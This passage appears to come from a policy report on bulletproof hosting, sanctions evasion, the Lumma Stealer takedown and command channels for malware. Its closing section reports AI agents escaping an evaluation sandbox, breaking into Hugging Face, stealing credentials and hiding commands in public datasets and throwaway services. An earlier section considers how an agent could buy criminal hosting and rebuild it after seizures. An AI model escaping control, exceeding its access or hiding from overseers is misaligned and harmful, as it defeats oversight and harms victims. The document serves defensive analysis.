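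Under *Cox*, Cloudflare would probably not be liable for copyright infringement just because it kept relaying the fake shop after a bootmaker complained that the shop had copied its photographs. A court could still order Cloudflare to stop. The ruling leaves other duties in place, including those under sanctions law and under the ICANN contract that requires registrars to act on phishing. In the EU, a host that knows about illegal content and fails to act promptly can lose the Digital Services Act's protection from liability.

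*Cox* offers less protection to a provider that seeks criminal customers. Cox sold ordinary internet access, but a host that advertises to pirates and promises to ignore complaints may supply the evidence of intent that the record companies lacked.

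## Bulletproof hosting under sanctions: Stark Industries, Aeza and Media Land

An ordinary hosting company will usually shut down a command server if a bank sends it evidence, but a bulletproof host promises its customers that it will ignore such complaints. Since 2025, governments have tried to put bulletproof hosts out of business through sanctions. The EU sanctioned Stark Industries in May 2025, the United States sanctioned Aeza in July, and the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land in November. All three networks kept running. Stark's successor was not seriously disrupted until May 2026, when Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers.

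### How a bulletproof host stays online

A host needs machines, internet addresses and at least one larger network to carry its traffic. Some bulletproof hosts, including the German one examined in *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021), have owned their buildings, which gives the police a place to raid. According to *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, bulletproof hosts increasingly resell servers that they have rented or stolen from honest companies.

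IP addresses come in blocks, often of 256. A host can lease blocks from another company or obtain them from an address registry, which in Europe is RIPE NCC. If the host also has its own autonomous system, it decides which larger networks carry its blocks. Each autonomous system has a number, and many security teams block traffic by that number. CISA warns that a host with a bad reputation can get a new number from an address registry in two to five business days and then announce the same blocks under it. The customers' servers keep their addresses, so malware that contacts a fixed address can still reach its command server.

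A host can hide its name behind a shell company, much as it can disguise its network with a new network number. Stark's address was in a London building shared with hundreds of other companies. CORRECTIV's *Hacks and propaganda* (2024) concluded that Stark was merely a shell for a Moldovan company, PQ Hosting. One of the owners had said in an interview that the British company kept PQ Hosting's name from appearing on its IP addresses.

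In March 2026, Virtualine, another bulletproof host, advertised an "additional protection plan" for customers who were the subject of a police request. Under the plan, it would move the customer's server to "another shell company not affiliated with Virtualine" and switch it back on, according to the US Department of Justice (2026), in *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation*.

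Reselling also makes takedowns harder. If a bulletproof host rents 50 servers in a legitimate data centre, the data centre knows only the host, not the criminals using the machines. It forwards a complaint to the host, which can move the criminal to a server somewhere else and report the problem solved. The data centre can end the whole contract, but the host usually has contracts with other data centres.

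The best evidence on the economics of bulletproof hosting comes from MaxiDed, a host that Dutch police shut down in 2018. Arman Noroozian and colleagues analysed its seized databases in *Platforms in Everything*, a 2019 USENIX Security paper. MaxiDed had become a marketplace where outside merchants offered servers from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies, so cutting off any one supplier would have achieved little. But profit margins were very thin, and the researchers thought that even a small rise in costs might have made the business unsustainable. The other promising target was the marketplace itself. Because MaxiDed's records end in 2018, they are a better guide to how such a business works than to how much it earns now.

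Many bulletproof hosts take cryptocurrency because a bank or card company could refuse a payment or give the customer's name to the police. Sanctions make cryptocurrency more important to these hosts, since banks in the sanctioning countries have to stop handling their money.

### Stark Industries

Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, set up Stark Industries Solutions in Britain in February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Pro-Russian hackers soon used its network for large denial-of-service attacks, and the EU sanctioned it for enabling Russian state-sponsored operations. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) reconstructs the company's moves from RIPE's database and other network records.

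| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| From 10 April | Stark's Russian address blocks begin moving to UFO Hosting, a Russian company founded in February |
| 8 May | Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service reports, from a leaked EU document, that sanctions on the brothers are coming |
| 13 May | PQ Hosting Plus, a Moldovan company, gets an entry in RIPE's database |
| 16 May | Recorded Future finds Stark's autonomous system registered to PQ Hosting Plus |
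| 20 May | The EU sanctions Stark and both brothers |
| 28–29 May | The Dutch company WorkTitans gets a RIPE entry; PQ.Hosting renames itself THE.Hosting; address blocks begin moving to WorkTitans |
| 23–24 June | WorkTitans registers its own autonomous system |

The press leak gave the brothers twelve days' notice, but it can't explain the transfers in April. Recorded Future, a security company, thinks Stark probably expected sanctions by then. The same email address appears in the records that control the RIPE entries of UFO Hosting, PQ Hosting Plus and WorkTitans, and Recorded Future attributes the address to a Russian network operator, Dmitrii Miasnikov. WorkTitans presented itself as a recruitment agency, but the vacancy search on its website didn't work.

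The EU made its sanctions on Stark easier to evade by leaving PQ.Hosting off the list, although it mentioned the company several times in its reasons for the sanctions. When they took effect, Stark's autonomous system was already registered to a company the EU hadn't listed. Recorded Future judged the sanctions largely ineffective, with no significant or lasting disruption to the service.

The cybercrime news site KrebsOnSecurity reported in September 2025 that the EU had sanctioned PQ Hosting and that Stark had rebranded just before the announcement, but the registry entries put the rebranding nine days after it. KrebsOnSecurity also found links to MIRhosting, a Dutch provider run by Andrey Nesterenko, that both the EU and Recorded Future had missed. Stark had reached the internet partly through MIRhosting, and WorkTitans had close ties to it. WorkTitans' founder, Youssef Zinad, had used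 a MIRhosting email address, and Nesterenko had described him as part of MIRhosting's legal team.

On 18 May 2026, nearly a year after the sanctions, the Dutch financial crime agency FIOD arrested Nesterenko and Zinad. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that investigators searched three businesses and two data centres and seized the 800 servers. THE.Hosting told customers that the data on their servers was lost and unrecoverable. WorkTitans' only connection to the wider internet ran through MIRhosting, which temporarily stopped serving it.

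The two men are accused of breaking sanctions law by making economic resources available, directly or indirectly, to sanctioned parties. Nesterenko denies supporting sanctions evasion and says the hardware and customers had passed to WorkTitans before the sanctions appeared. FIOD says much of the infrastructure moved shortly after the sanctions, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2026). The RIPE entries support FIOD's timing for the addresses, but they don't record when servers or customers changed hands. Even an earlier transfer might not settle the matter, because FIOD believes WorkTitans was a front for the sanctioned parties.

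The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, cited by KrebsOnSecurity, found that WorkTitans and MIRhosting were the networks most used in pro-Russian attacks on Danish public bodies during the week of Denmark's local elections in November 2025. MIRhosting replied that it had seen no unusual traffic that week and had received no complaints. If de Volkskrant is right, attackers were still using the network six months after the EU sanctioned its previous owner.

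### Aeza

Russian authorities arrested some of the leaders of Aeza Group, based in St Petersburg, before any foreign government sanctioned the company. Police searched its office on 1 April 2025. A Moscow court then ordered the pre-trial detention of Yuri Bozoyan, who ran the company, and two employees, as The Insider's *Moscow court arrests CEO of Aeza Group* reports. Police also arrested a co-founder, Arsenii Penzev. The charges against Bozoyan and the employees concerned drug trafficking and membership of a criminal group, not the malware that Aeza's customers were using against foreigners.

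The United States added Aeza to its sanctions list on 1 July. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, the company had hosted ransomware, the password-stealing programs Meduza and Lumma, and BlackSprut, a Russian drug market. The arrests hadn't stopped Aeza from operating, because another part-owner, Igor Knyazev, was managing it while Bozoyan and Penzev were away.

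According to VSquare, Penzev told Czech journalists that BlackSprut had been a reseller's customer and that Aeza had ended the contract after many reports from Spamhaus. But the Treasury alleges that Aeza's technical director oversaw the details of putting BlackSprut on the company's servers. An outsider has trouble telling an honest host with a bad reseller from a bulletproof host that uses resellers as an excuse, because the complaints and replies look the same in both cases.

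Within three weeks of the sanctions, on 20 July, the security firm Silent Push saw blocks of Aeza's IP addresses begin moving to a new autonomous system belonging to the British company Hypercore. The system had received its number on 10 July and already had more than 2,100 addresses, far more than usual for a new network.

The United States sanctioned Hypercore on 19 November, four months after Silent Push noticed the move. It also sanctioned Aeza's new director, Maksim Makarov, and companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan. According to the Treasury, as reported by Paganini (2025) in *Coordinated sanctions hit Russian bulletproof hosting providers enabling top ransomware Ops*, Makarov led the sanctions evasion and a colleague, Ilya Zakirov, set up front companies and payment channels. Britain sanctioned Aeza Group the same day.

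US sanctions already cover any company that listed parties own by half or more, even if the Treasury hasn't named it, so in principle a front company doesn't avoid them. But a network operator that sells Hypercore a connection is dealing with a British company whose directors it has never heard of, and may have no reason to suspect Aeza until the government publishes Hypercore's name. The Treasury can impose civil penalties even on a company that didn't know it was dealing with a sanctioned party. Suppliers therefore have good reason to check the history of a new customer's address blocks, which in Hypercore's case was public and led straight back to Aeza.

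In October 2026 the Swedish digital rights organisation Qurium published *Sanctioned, Still Connected*, on how Aeza's supply chain had survived. In *Семь бед — один ребрендинг*, a Russian news report on the investigation, Antipov (2026) says the infrastructure was operating under new names and had grown from 6,400 addresses to 137,000 in four years. The four years began well before the sanctions, so the figures don't show how much of that growth came after them, but they make it hard to believe that sanctions crippled the business. VSquare reports that Aeza is not on the EU's sanctions list and can still operate in Europe, and that the European Commission declined to comment on whether it would add the company.

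### Media Land and the hosts that followed

Media Land, also in St Petersburg, belongs to Aleksandr Volosovik, known on criminal forums as Yalishanda. The National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* says he had supported online crime for almost a decade and that his customers included the ransomware groups LockBit and Black Basta. The joint sanctions of November 2025 named Volosovik, two associates, Media Land and its sister company ML.Cloud, though the governments' lists differed slightly. The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support* reports that attackers had used Media Land against critical infrastructure in the United States.

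Unlike Stark and Aeza, Media Land kept a network running under its own name. Team Cymru's *MediaLand Isn't Dormant* found its autonomous system still announcing about 2,048 addresses, or eight blocks of 256. A Russian company with Russian connections and customers who pay in cryptocurrency may not need to hide from Western sanctions. But keeping the network under its own name also makes Media Land easier to block, because other networks know exactly which addresses it uses.

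The EU sanctioned Volosovik, Media Land and ML.Cloud on 13 July 2026, almost eight months after the other governments. InternetUA's *ЄС запровадив санкції проти низки росіян і компаній за кібератаки* (2026) reports that the EU and Britain coordinated cyber sanctions that day for the first time. The US State Department has offered a $10 million reward for information in the case. None of these reports mentions an arrest of Volosovik or a seizure of Media Land's servers.

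Intel 471's *A new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge* identified several new services that had been advertising since July 2025, two of them run by people it associates with Yalishanda. Another, OtusCloud, lets customers order servers and domain names through a Telegram bot. The arrival of these competitors suggests that the trade is still attractive despite sanctions, although some of them may be the old hosts under new names.

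Police in several countries have since turned to Virtualine and other hosts. On 27 October 2026, the United States announced that it had seized virtualine.net, the company's sales website. The seizure closes a sales channel but doesn't switch off the servers that customers have already rented. The next day, *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026) described a raid on a Dutch data centre that housed an unnamed bulletproof host. Dutch police obtained information on more than 3,000 customers and said they were now looking for them. Neither announcement links the two cases.

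### What can still stop a host that ignores complaints

Upstream networks can refuse to carry a host's traffic. In 2008, servers at McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, controlled several of the largest spam botnets. Brian Krebs, a journalist at the *Washington Post*, gave McColo's upstream providers evidence of its activities, and the two main ones, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, cut it off on 11 November. Spam fell by about 70 per cent, according to Google's Postini mail-filtering service, and took roughly four months to return to its earlier level.

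McColo briefly got back online a few days later through another provider. During those hours, a botnet operator sent infected computers the address of a new command server. The computers had stayed infected while McColo was offline, so the spammers only needed a way to reach them again.

McColo was a much easier target than today's hosts because a large share of the world's spam depended on machines it hosted in one place with two main connections. MaxiDed's servers were spread over hundreds of suppliers, so no single upstream network could have disconnected them all. Even a host with one main connection may have others ready. WorkTitans' entry in the RIPE database listed ten neighbouring networks, though such entries show the links a network has declared, not necessarily the ones it uses. An upstream company may also be unwilling to help. KrebsOnSecurity's reporting suggests that the people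 behind WorkTitans and MIRhosting were too closely connected for one company to act as a check on the other.

Address registries are slower but harder to replace, since a host that wants its own IP addresses and network number has to deal with one. Recorded Future argues that sanctions will keep failing unless RIPE NCC intervenes when a suspicious company moves its resources. RIPE NCC could ask more questions before it registers a new company's network or approves a transfer from a company that the press has just named. It would need clear rules, because thousands of honest firms also buy, sell and transfer address blocks. A registry also doesn't control any routers, so cancelling a host's registration would take the host offline only if other networks stopped accepting its route announcements.

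Sanctions cut a host off from suppliers in the sanctioning country, and they gave Dutch prosecutors their case against Nesterenko and Zinad. FIOD didn't have to prove that either man had taken part in a cyberattack, only that he had knowingly helped a listed party, which may be easier. But when a listing follows twelve days of press coverage and omits the parent company, the host has time to move its business to a company that isn't listed. Governments could list known affiliates on the same day as the host and watch public IP address records for transfers in the weeks before.

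A raid does more damage, because a host can't make up for seized servers by changing its name. Investigators may also find customer records, as they did in Limburg. But Dutch police can raid a data centre in Dronten, not one in St Petersburg, and Russian police arrested Aeza's managers over drugs sold in Russia. That gives hosts a reason to keep their servers in Russia, although many customers want servers in Western Europe, where connections to their victims are fast and the IP addresses look less suspicious.

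### CISA's guidance and the risk of overblocking

On 19 November 2025, the day of the sanctions on Media Land, CISA and its partners in the United States, Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published guidance on how internet providers and companies can block bulletproof hosts themselves. The guidance advises them to build a list of addresses and networks that are very likely malicious, update it automatically, share it with others, filter traffic at the edge of their own networks and record why they added each filter.

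According to the guidance, blocking a whole autonomous system can cut off honest users. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 addresses and a bulletproof host has quietly rented 50 of them. Blocking the data centre's entire network also blocks the other 9,950. Blocking only the 50 avoids this, but the filter goes out of date as soon as the host rents different addresses, and whoever gets the old ones next is blocked.

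When Aeza moved to Hypercore, its address blocks stayed the same and only the network number changed, so a filter on the blocks would have kept working, while a filter on the number alone would not. Neither filter is very reliable against a host that rents a few servers in different places. CISA therefore asks providers to decide case by case whether to filter single addresses, address blocks or whole networks, and to give people a quick way to report mistakes, a more careful approach than the Spanish football blocking.

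CISA also suggests that providers agree on a fixed blocking period, such as 90 days, for all the malicious address ranges in a network. When it ends, they would ask the network's operator or its upstream provider to confirm that the abusive customers are gone, and renew the block if nothing has changed. This puts pressure on a careless data centre that wants its addresses to work again, but a true bulletproof host could use the 90 days to set up under another autonomous system number.

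The most useful advice may be to check customers before renting them anything. A provider can verify identity documents and company details, or ask for a one-cent bank payment. CISA notes that bulletproof hosts often use phone numbers that can receive messages but not send them, so it suggests having new customers send the provider a code. If MaxiDed's thin margins are typical, even modest checks could hurt bulletproof hosts, because they would have to pay for better false identities each time a supplier threw them out. A stated aim of the guidance is to push criminals towards legitimate hosts, which respond to complaints and police requests.

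### What an AI agent would change

There is no clear public evidence that an AI agent has found and paid bulletproof hosts, and moved between them, on its own. The published accounts of Stark, Aeza and Media Land describe customers such as ransomware groups and state-backed hackers. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a test of whether AI agents assist with illegal tasks, includes an answer that suggests looking for the names of such hosts in US indictments, academic papers and security reports. Any patient person could do this research with a search engine, and it does not involve renting a server.

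However, a capable agent could probably complete each of these steps. Virtualine advertised on open criminal forums. OtusCloud's Telegram bot takes orders as text messages, which a program can send at least as easily as a person. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet could pay without a bank account, and a seller that promises no questions is unlikely to care whether its customer is human. The identity checks that CISA recommends would be a greater obstacle at an honest host. An agent with only a wallet can't make a one-cent bank payment, although one working for a criminal could use that person's account or a stolen identity.

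Speed would be of limited help to an agent, because these hosts often move their customers themselves. When Aeza's address blocks went to Hypercore, a customer's server could keep the same address without the customer doing anything. The slow steps are founding companies, getting network numbers and persuading another network to carry the traffic. An agent could fill in the forms, but the registry would still take two to five business days, and somebody would have to appear as the company's director.

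The Dutch seizure, by contrast, was sudden, and THE.Hosting's customers lost their data for good unless they had copies elsewhere. A person might notice the next morning and spend a day finding a new host. An agent that checked its server every minute could start a replacement from a backup almost at once and point its domain name at the new address. Stark's cheapest server cost €5.99 a month in 2024, so five spares would have cost about €30 a month. Ordinary failover scripts can already switch to a spare that someone has prepared. An agent could also open an account with a host it had never used, deal with the support staff in Russian and fix whatever broke in the move.

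An AI agent would also face the risks that human customers do. A bulletproof host can take the money and disappear, and a cheated customer can hardly go to court. Criminals rely on forum reputations to judge sellers, but sellers can fake them. An agent that opens accounts with ten hosts also leaves records of its messages and payments in ten customer databases. If police seize one of them, as they did in Limburg, they can trace the payments towards whoever funded the wallet.

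## The 2025 seizure of Lumma Stealer's domains, and its return

In May 2025, Microsoft and police in several countries seized or blocked about 2,300 domain names used by Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords from Windows computers. The operators had servers running again within days. Their operation collapsed again in September, after somebody published what appeared to be their names and home addresses, but Lumma was still infecting computers in 2026.

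Lumma is an infostealer, a program that copies saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets from a victim's computer and sends them to a command server. Its developers rent it to other criminals, called affiliates, who find their own victims. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* shows price plans from $250 to $20,000 and places the main developer, known as "Shamel", in Russia. He said in November 2023 that he had about 400 active clients.

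### How the seizure worked

Microsoft filed its case on 13 May 2025 and obtained an order from a federal court in Georgia. Microsoft redirected more than 1,300 of the domains to its own sinkholes, including 300 that police had acted on with Europol's support. Other companies suspended or blocked the rest. The sinkholes let Microsoft record which computers were still trying to reach Lumma. Microsoft had found more than 394,000 infected computers in the two months before the seizure. Europol and Microsoft said they had cut off communication between the malware and its victims, according to ITPro's *394,000 Windows devices have been infected with Lumma Stealer malware*.

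Lumma's operators hid their command servers behind Cloudflare's relay. Cloudflare (2025) says that it repeatedly flagged their domains and suspended their accounts. It also put warning pages in front of malicious domains, but found in February 2025 that the malware could get past them. Cloudflare then added Turnstile, a test meant to stop automated visitors, to the warning page. In May it put the new page in front of the command servers' domains and the market where criminals bought stolen passwords.

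Cloudflare couldn't have held the domains by itself, because the operators could have switched to other name servers at their registrar. Microsoft therefore arranged for the registries to act as well, so that a change at the registrar would have no effect. One of the companies it thanked, GMO Registry, is based in Japan. A US court order doesn't automatically bind a foreign registry, so an operation like this depends partly on voluntary help.

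The US Justice Department separately seized five domains that hosted Lumma's user panels, the pages where affiliates logged in to use the malware. The department's *Justice Department Seizes Domains Behind Major Information-Stealing Malware Operation* reports that the government seized two domains on 19 May, the operators told customers about three replacements on 20 May, and the government seized those the next day. An AI agent could have set up new panels within minutes instead of a day. But it would still have had to tell hundreds of customers where to find them, and investigators could have read the same announcement.

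### How far Lumma recovered

On 24 May, Lumma's developer gave his own version of the takedown on XSS, a crime forum. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports his claim that police couldn't physically take the main server because it was in a country beyond their reach. He said they had broken in remotely and erased its disks twice, including the backups. He also said they had replaced the login panel with a fake one that collected customers' IP addresses and sought access to their webcams. The Justice Department's announcement covers the domains and panels but doesn't mention a wiped server.

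If the developer was telling the truth, the operators lost much more than their domains and still recovered quickly. Recorded Future (2025) found that the operators had rebuilt their infrastructure within days, and in August it saw no sign of affiliates leaving. Trend Micro found that the number of its customers' accounts targeted by Lumma dipped only slightly in May and returned to its usual level during June and July.

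ESET (2025), a security company that took part in the seizure, also reported a quick revival. From June the operators registered dozens of new domains a week, with servers in Russia, and ESET says detections soon reached levels similar to those before the seizure. But the recovery looks much weaker in its totals. ESET detected Lumma more than 60,000 times in the six months to May 2025 and fewer than 9,000 times in the next six, a fall of 86 per cent. If Lumma had returned to its earlier average of about 10,000 detections a month for just July and August, those months alone would have produced about 20,000, more than twice the half-year's total.

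Trend Micro and ESET each see only their own customers' computers, so Lumma may have recovered among one company's customers but not the other's. In ESET's data, however, the operators were far more successful at replacing their domains than at finding new victims.

One likely reason is that they lost distributors. Many victims had caught Lumma from fake CAPTCHA pages, which tell visitors to prove they are human by pasting a command into Windows. ESET's detections of these pages fell from more than 1.6 million to fewer than 60,000 between the same two periods, and it thinks several groups may have given up on them after the seizure. But ESET (2026) reports that detections of the wider technique, known as ClickFix, rose by 108 per cent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, though the attackers may have been delivering other malware.

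The second collapse began on 17 September 2025, when someone posted on a forum that the operators' Telegram accounts had been stolen. A website called Lumma Rats had also begun publishing the alleged operators' photographs, home addresses and bank account numbers. Nobody has independently verified these details. ESET saw the number of active command domains start to drop sharply that day. New ones appeared within a week, and by 7 October the daily count was back to normal. Trend Micro saw attacks increase again from the week of 20 October.

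In February 2026, Bitdefender's *LummaStealer Is Getting a Second Life Alongside CastleLoader* described Lumma as "back at scale" and said its operators had moved to bulletproof hosts after the seizure. In April, *Remus* (Krejsa and Rubín, 2026) reported that Lumma campaigns were still active around the world and identified a new variant, also called Remus, that shares unusual code with Lumma. The variant's earliest known test copies date from 16 September 2025, the day before the forum post, and criminals began using it against victims in early 2026.

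### How malware finds its operators after a domain is lost

An operator can easily replace a domain, but copies of the malware already in circulation also need a way to find the new server. The simplest solution is to give each copy a list of spare domains. Microsoft's *Lumma Stealer* (2025) describes such a list, which the developers regularly updated and reordered. Affiliates could pay extra to add a private domain.

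Researchers can extract the list of domains from a copy of the malware, and registrars or registries can then suspend every domain on it. This harms hardly anyone else if criminals registered the domains themselves. A copy can still reach its server if even one of its domains works, so Microsoft tried to seize all the domains together. But Microsoft could seize only the domains it had found, and newer copies could carry a new list.

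Some other malware generates domain names by formula. The infected computer and the operator run the same calculation, often based on the date, to produce the same names. If the formula gives 1,000 names a day, the operator needs to register only one of them, while defenders have to deal with all 1,000. Defenders who work out the formula can calculate future names and ask registries to block them before anyone registers them. The registries need to check the list first, since a generated name may already belong to an honest owner. Microsoft's description of Lumma doesn't include this method.

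Lumma's developers also used public websites to direct the malware to working servers. It first checked a Telegram channel for a server address. If that and every domain on its list failed, it checked a profile on the gaming platform Steam. The operators could edit either page to send months-old copies of Lumma to a new server without updating them.

Telegram or Steam can delete one channel or profile with almost no effect on other users. An employer or internet provider can usually block only the whole platform, which would cut off everyone on its network who uses it. None of the announcements about the May operation says that Telegram or Steam removed Lumma's pointers. If the Telegram channel stayed up, the operators could have redirected existing copies as soon as they had a new server, which would help explain the quick recovery.

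A pointer can look like ordinary text. PoeLLM, a botnet from 2026, took its server's location from changing words in a poem. A host that receives a complaint about a fake bank page can see the problem, but a poem looks harmless until somebody explains how the malware reads it. Deleting a poem from an ordinary website would affect few people, if any, but a filter for poems with hidden addresses would also remove innocent ones.

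Remus stores its pointer on Ethereum in a smart contract, a small program that can also hold data. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public database copied across many independent computers. Flashpoint's *Remus Stealer* found that the malware tries several ordinary domains first and uses the contract as a last resort. Elastic's *REVSTEALER ramps up* describes another infostealer that does much the same on the Polygon blockchain.

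Because no company can delete the contract, Krejsa and Rubín call this kind of pointer "effectively immune to takedowns", but companies can still interfere with how the malware uses it. Remus doesn't keep its own copy of the blockchain, so it sends its query through a public gateway, a server that looks up blockchain data for other programs. The gateway's operator could refuse queries about that one contract with little effect on anyone else, but the criminals could switch to another gateway in the next version. A business could also block the gateway on its own network, which would cut off both Remus and any legitimate software there that depended on it.

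The command server that the pointer leads to also remains vulnerable to takedown. Krejsa and Rubín list seven bare IP addresses for Remus, which hosting providers can act against. The other addresses use domain names, which registrars and registries can act against. Because the contract is public, defenders can also read it and report each new server as soon as its address appears.

### Whether the seizure was worth it

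Critics can reasonably ask whether these operations are mostly for show. Recorded Future concluded from the Lumma case that even effective disruptions often cause only short setbacks. In 2026, Dutch police announced in *Operation Endgame* that police had taken two other infostealers, Amadey and StealC, offline "again".

The best measurements of repeated seizures come from the study of booters described earlier. The first wave reduced the number of attacks for a few weeks, but the second had little measurable effect. However, discussions among customers and operators suggested that the two waves together had made them feel less safe, and some operators left the business.

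The returning booters also lost most of their visitors, who had to find the new domains. Lumma was less exposed to this kind of loss because its operators could send affiliates a new panel address over Telegram, and its victims never chose to visit a Lumma domain. The seizure could therefore help mainly by stopping infections and making the service harder to run.

Even a short interruption can protect many people. Microsoft reported 394,000 infected computers in two months, or roughly 6,500 a day. If the seizure had halved that rate for two weeks, it would have prevented about 45,000 infections. This is only an illustration, because the published data don't show how many infections the seizure prevented worldwide, and some affiliates would have switched to another infostealer. But a stolen password can lead to an empty bank account or a ransomware attack, so preventing even a fraction of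 that number would be worth considerable effort.

The direct cost to the operators was small. ICANN puts the average price of a phishing domain at $4.71, so replacing all 2,300 would cost about $10,800. If each of Shamel's 400 clients bought the cheapest plan once, he would take in $100,000. The lost working time and missed sales probably hurt more. Microsoft correctly argues that rebuilding takes time and money, but an AI agent could reduce the time by registering domains, setting up servers and testing them without help.

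The seizure also pushed Lumma towards companies that were harder for Western police to reach. Trend Micro found that the operators greatly reduced their use of Cloudflare and moved many domains to Russian data centres. Complaints to these new hosts were less likely to succeed, but the domains that moved no longer shared Cloudflare's addresses with other sites, so networks could block them with less harm to legitimate sites.

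It is harder to tell how much the seizure damaged trust in Lumma. Customers had reason to worry when the developer himself said police had put up a fake login panel. Recorded Future still saw no exodus in August, but by the end of the year ESET reported that many affiliates were looking for a more reliable service. A competitor, Vidar, had released a major update in October. By then the operators had also lost their Telegram accounts and perhaps their anonymity, so the domain seizure was not the only possible cause. An AI agent running such a service would have no home address to publish, although its owner would.

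None of the announcements about the Lumma operation mentions an arrest. The sinkholes helped Microsoft identify victims, but investigators can't identify the person behind a command server from the sinkhole logs. The seized panels were more promising for investigators because affiliates had to log in to them.

Other operations have combined seizures with arrests or warrants. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) describes a separate action in the same week as Lumma's, in which authorities obtained arrest warrants for 20 people and took down more than 300 servers. That month Europol (2025) announced that Poland had arrested four administrators of booter services and the United States had seized nine domains. Police have a better chance of ending a service when they also pursue its operators, provided those operators live in a country that will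 arrest them.

Where arrests aren't possible, defenders need to keep taking domains after the first big operation. The Justice Department did this with Lumma's panels, but the operators went on to register dozens of command domains a week through the summer. Registrars don't need a court order to act on each of these domains. Every domain name on Krejsa and Rubín's list of Remus servers ends in a generic top-level domain, such as .biz or .pics, so ICANN's contract already requires the registrar to act once it has evidence of malware.

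## The command servers behind AI-run intrusions in 2026

Lumma's operators had to keep buying domains and renting servers so that infected computers could reach them. OpenAI's models did neither when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because they passed their commands through websites anyone can use. Criminals who ran AI agents that year used a mix of rented servers, other people's AI models and models they ran themselves, so the companies that could stop them varied from case to case.

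### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

During a test of their ability to exploit software flaws, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which they expected to hold the answers. OpenAI had set up the test and turned off some of the models' usual safeguards, but nobody directed the individual steps of the attack.

Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 agent actions that investigators recovered, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July (summary quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). That is an average of about 163 an hour for four and a half days. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents took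 less than 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrative access across several clusters (groups of linked servers).

The agents never set up a server of their own. They used these services instead:

| Service | Ordinary use | What the agents used it for |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's container (an isolated computing environment) on Modal, a cloud company | Running the customer's code | A base for directing the attack |
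| A request-capture site | Showing developers what their software sends | The main command channel, over more than 100 single-use addresses |
| Paste and file-drop sites | Sharing text and files | Storing further attack programs |
| Public datasets on Hugging Face | Sharing data for AI work | Passing commands, results and stolen files |
| An open relay on a Hugging Face Space | Fetching pages from other sites | Getting traffic out when the direct route was blocked |
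| A user's account at a storage company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | Storing software packages | Keeping stolen credentials and attack files |

One of Modal's customers had left a public endpoint unsecured, and the agents took over that customer's container, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Modal's own platform wasn't breached.

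The datasets worked as dead drops, where one party leaves material for another to collect without the two connecting directly. According to OpenAI, a program on the compromised machines fetched a command file from a public dataset every five seconds, ran any new commands and uploaded the results to the same dataset. Lumma had used Telegram and Steam pages only to direct its malware to a server, but this dataset carried the commands themselves, so there was no separate server for a hosting provider to shut down.

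### Who could have cut the agents off

The request-capture site could have deleted any address the agents were using, but the agents went through more than 100 in four and a half days, about one an hour. If the site had taken 48 hours to handle a complaint, the target SSAC suggested for DNS abuse, the agents would have used more than 40 others by then. To stop them from using the site, it would have needed to spot the pattern and block whoever was creating the addresses. Even then, the agents had other channels, and Hugging Face found that they switched when one was blocked, according to a passage of *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quoted by skybrian.

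The container on Modal was the closest thing to a conventional command server, because the agents used it as a base throughout the campaign. Modal or its customer could have stopped it without affecting anyone else. That would have seriously set the agents back, but it might not have ended the attack. OpenAI describes one case in which the agents used a website screenshot service to turn data into a picture, then read the data back from the picture.

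Hugging Face was both the victim and one of the hosts. If it had deleted a dataset that carried commands, the compromised machines would have stopped receiving new commands from that dataset within seconds. But while the original flaw remained unpatched, the agents could have broken in again and installed a program that checked a different host for commands.

The intrusion ended after Hugging Face's security team cut network access on 13 July, according to noze. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company closed the flaws, revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face therefore stopped the attack on its own network. noze lists the outside services only by type and doesn't mention any of them closing an account or removing a file.

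Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' logs from the container on Modal during what it calls a "counter-intervention". The summary Schneier quotes doesn't explain what this involved or whether the container's owner agreed to it.

OpenAI was running the models, so it could have stopped the agents completely, but it didn't find evidence of their involvement until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. It then stopped the evaluation and began removing the files at Organization 1. By 23 July it had shut down the work involving the main model's family, apart from one version that it found and stopped on 29 July.

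The account at Organization 1 helped OpenAI and Hugging Face realise they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files there, and Hugging Face had come across the same account in its own investigation. If the storage company had deleted everything after a first complaint, that evidence might have disappeared. OpenAI saved copies of the files before removing them, a sensible model for other takedowns.

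### What the dead drops exposed

A public dead drop lets an attacker hide among honest users, but anyone who finds it can also read its contents. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, examines two Hugging Face repositories that the agents had left public. HiddenLayer catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them, including the agents' tools, four different command systems and stolen files. The uploads spanned only eight hours and 36 minutes on 11 and 12 July.

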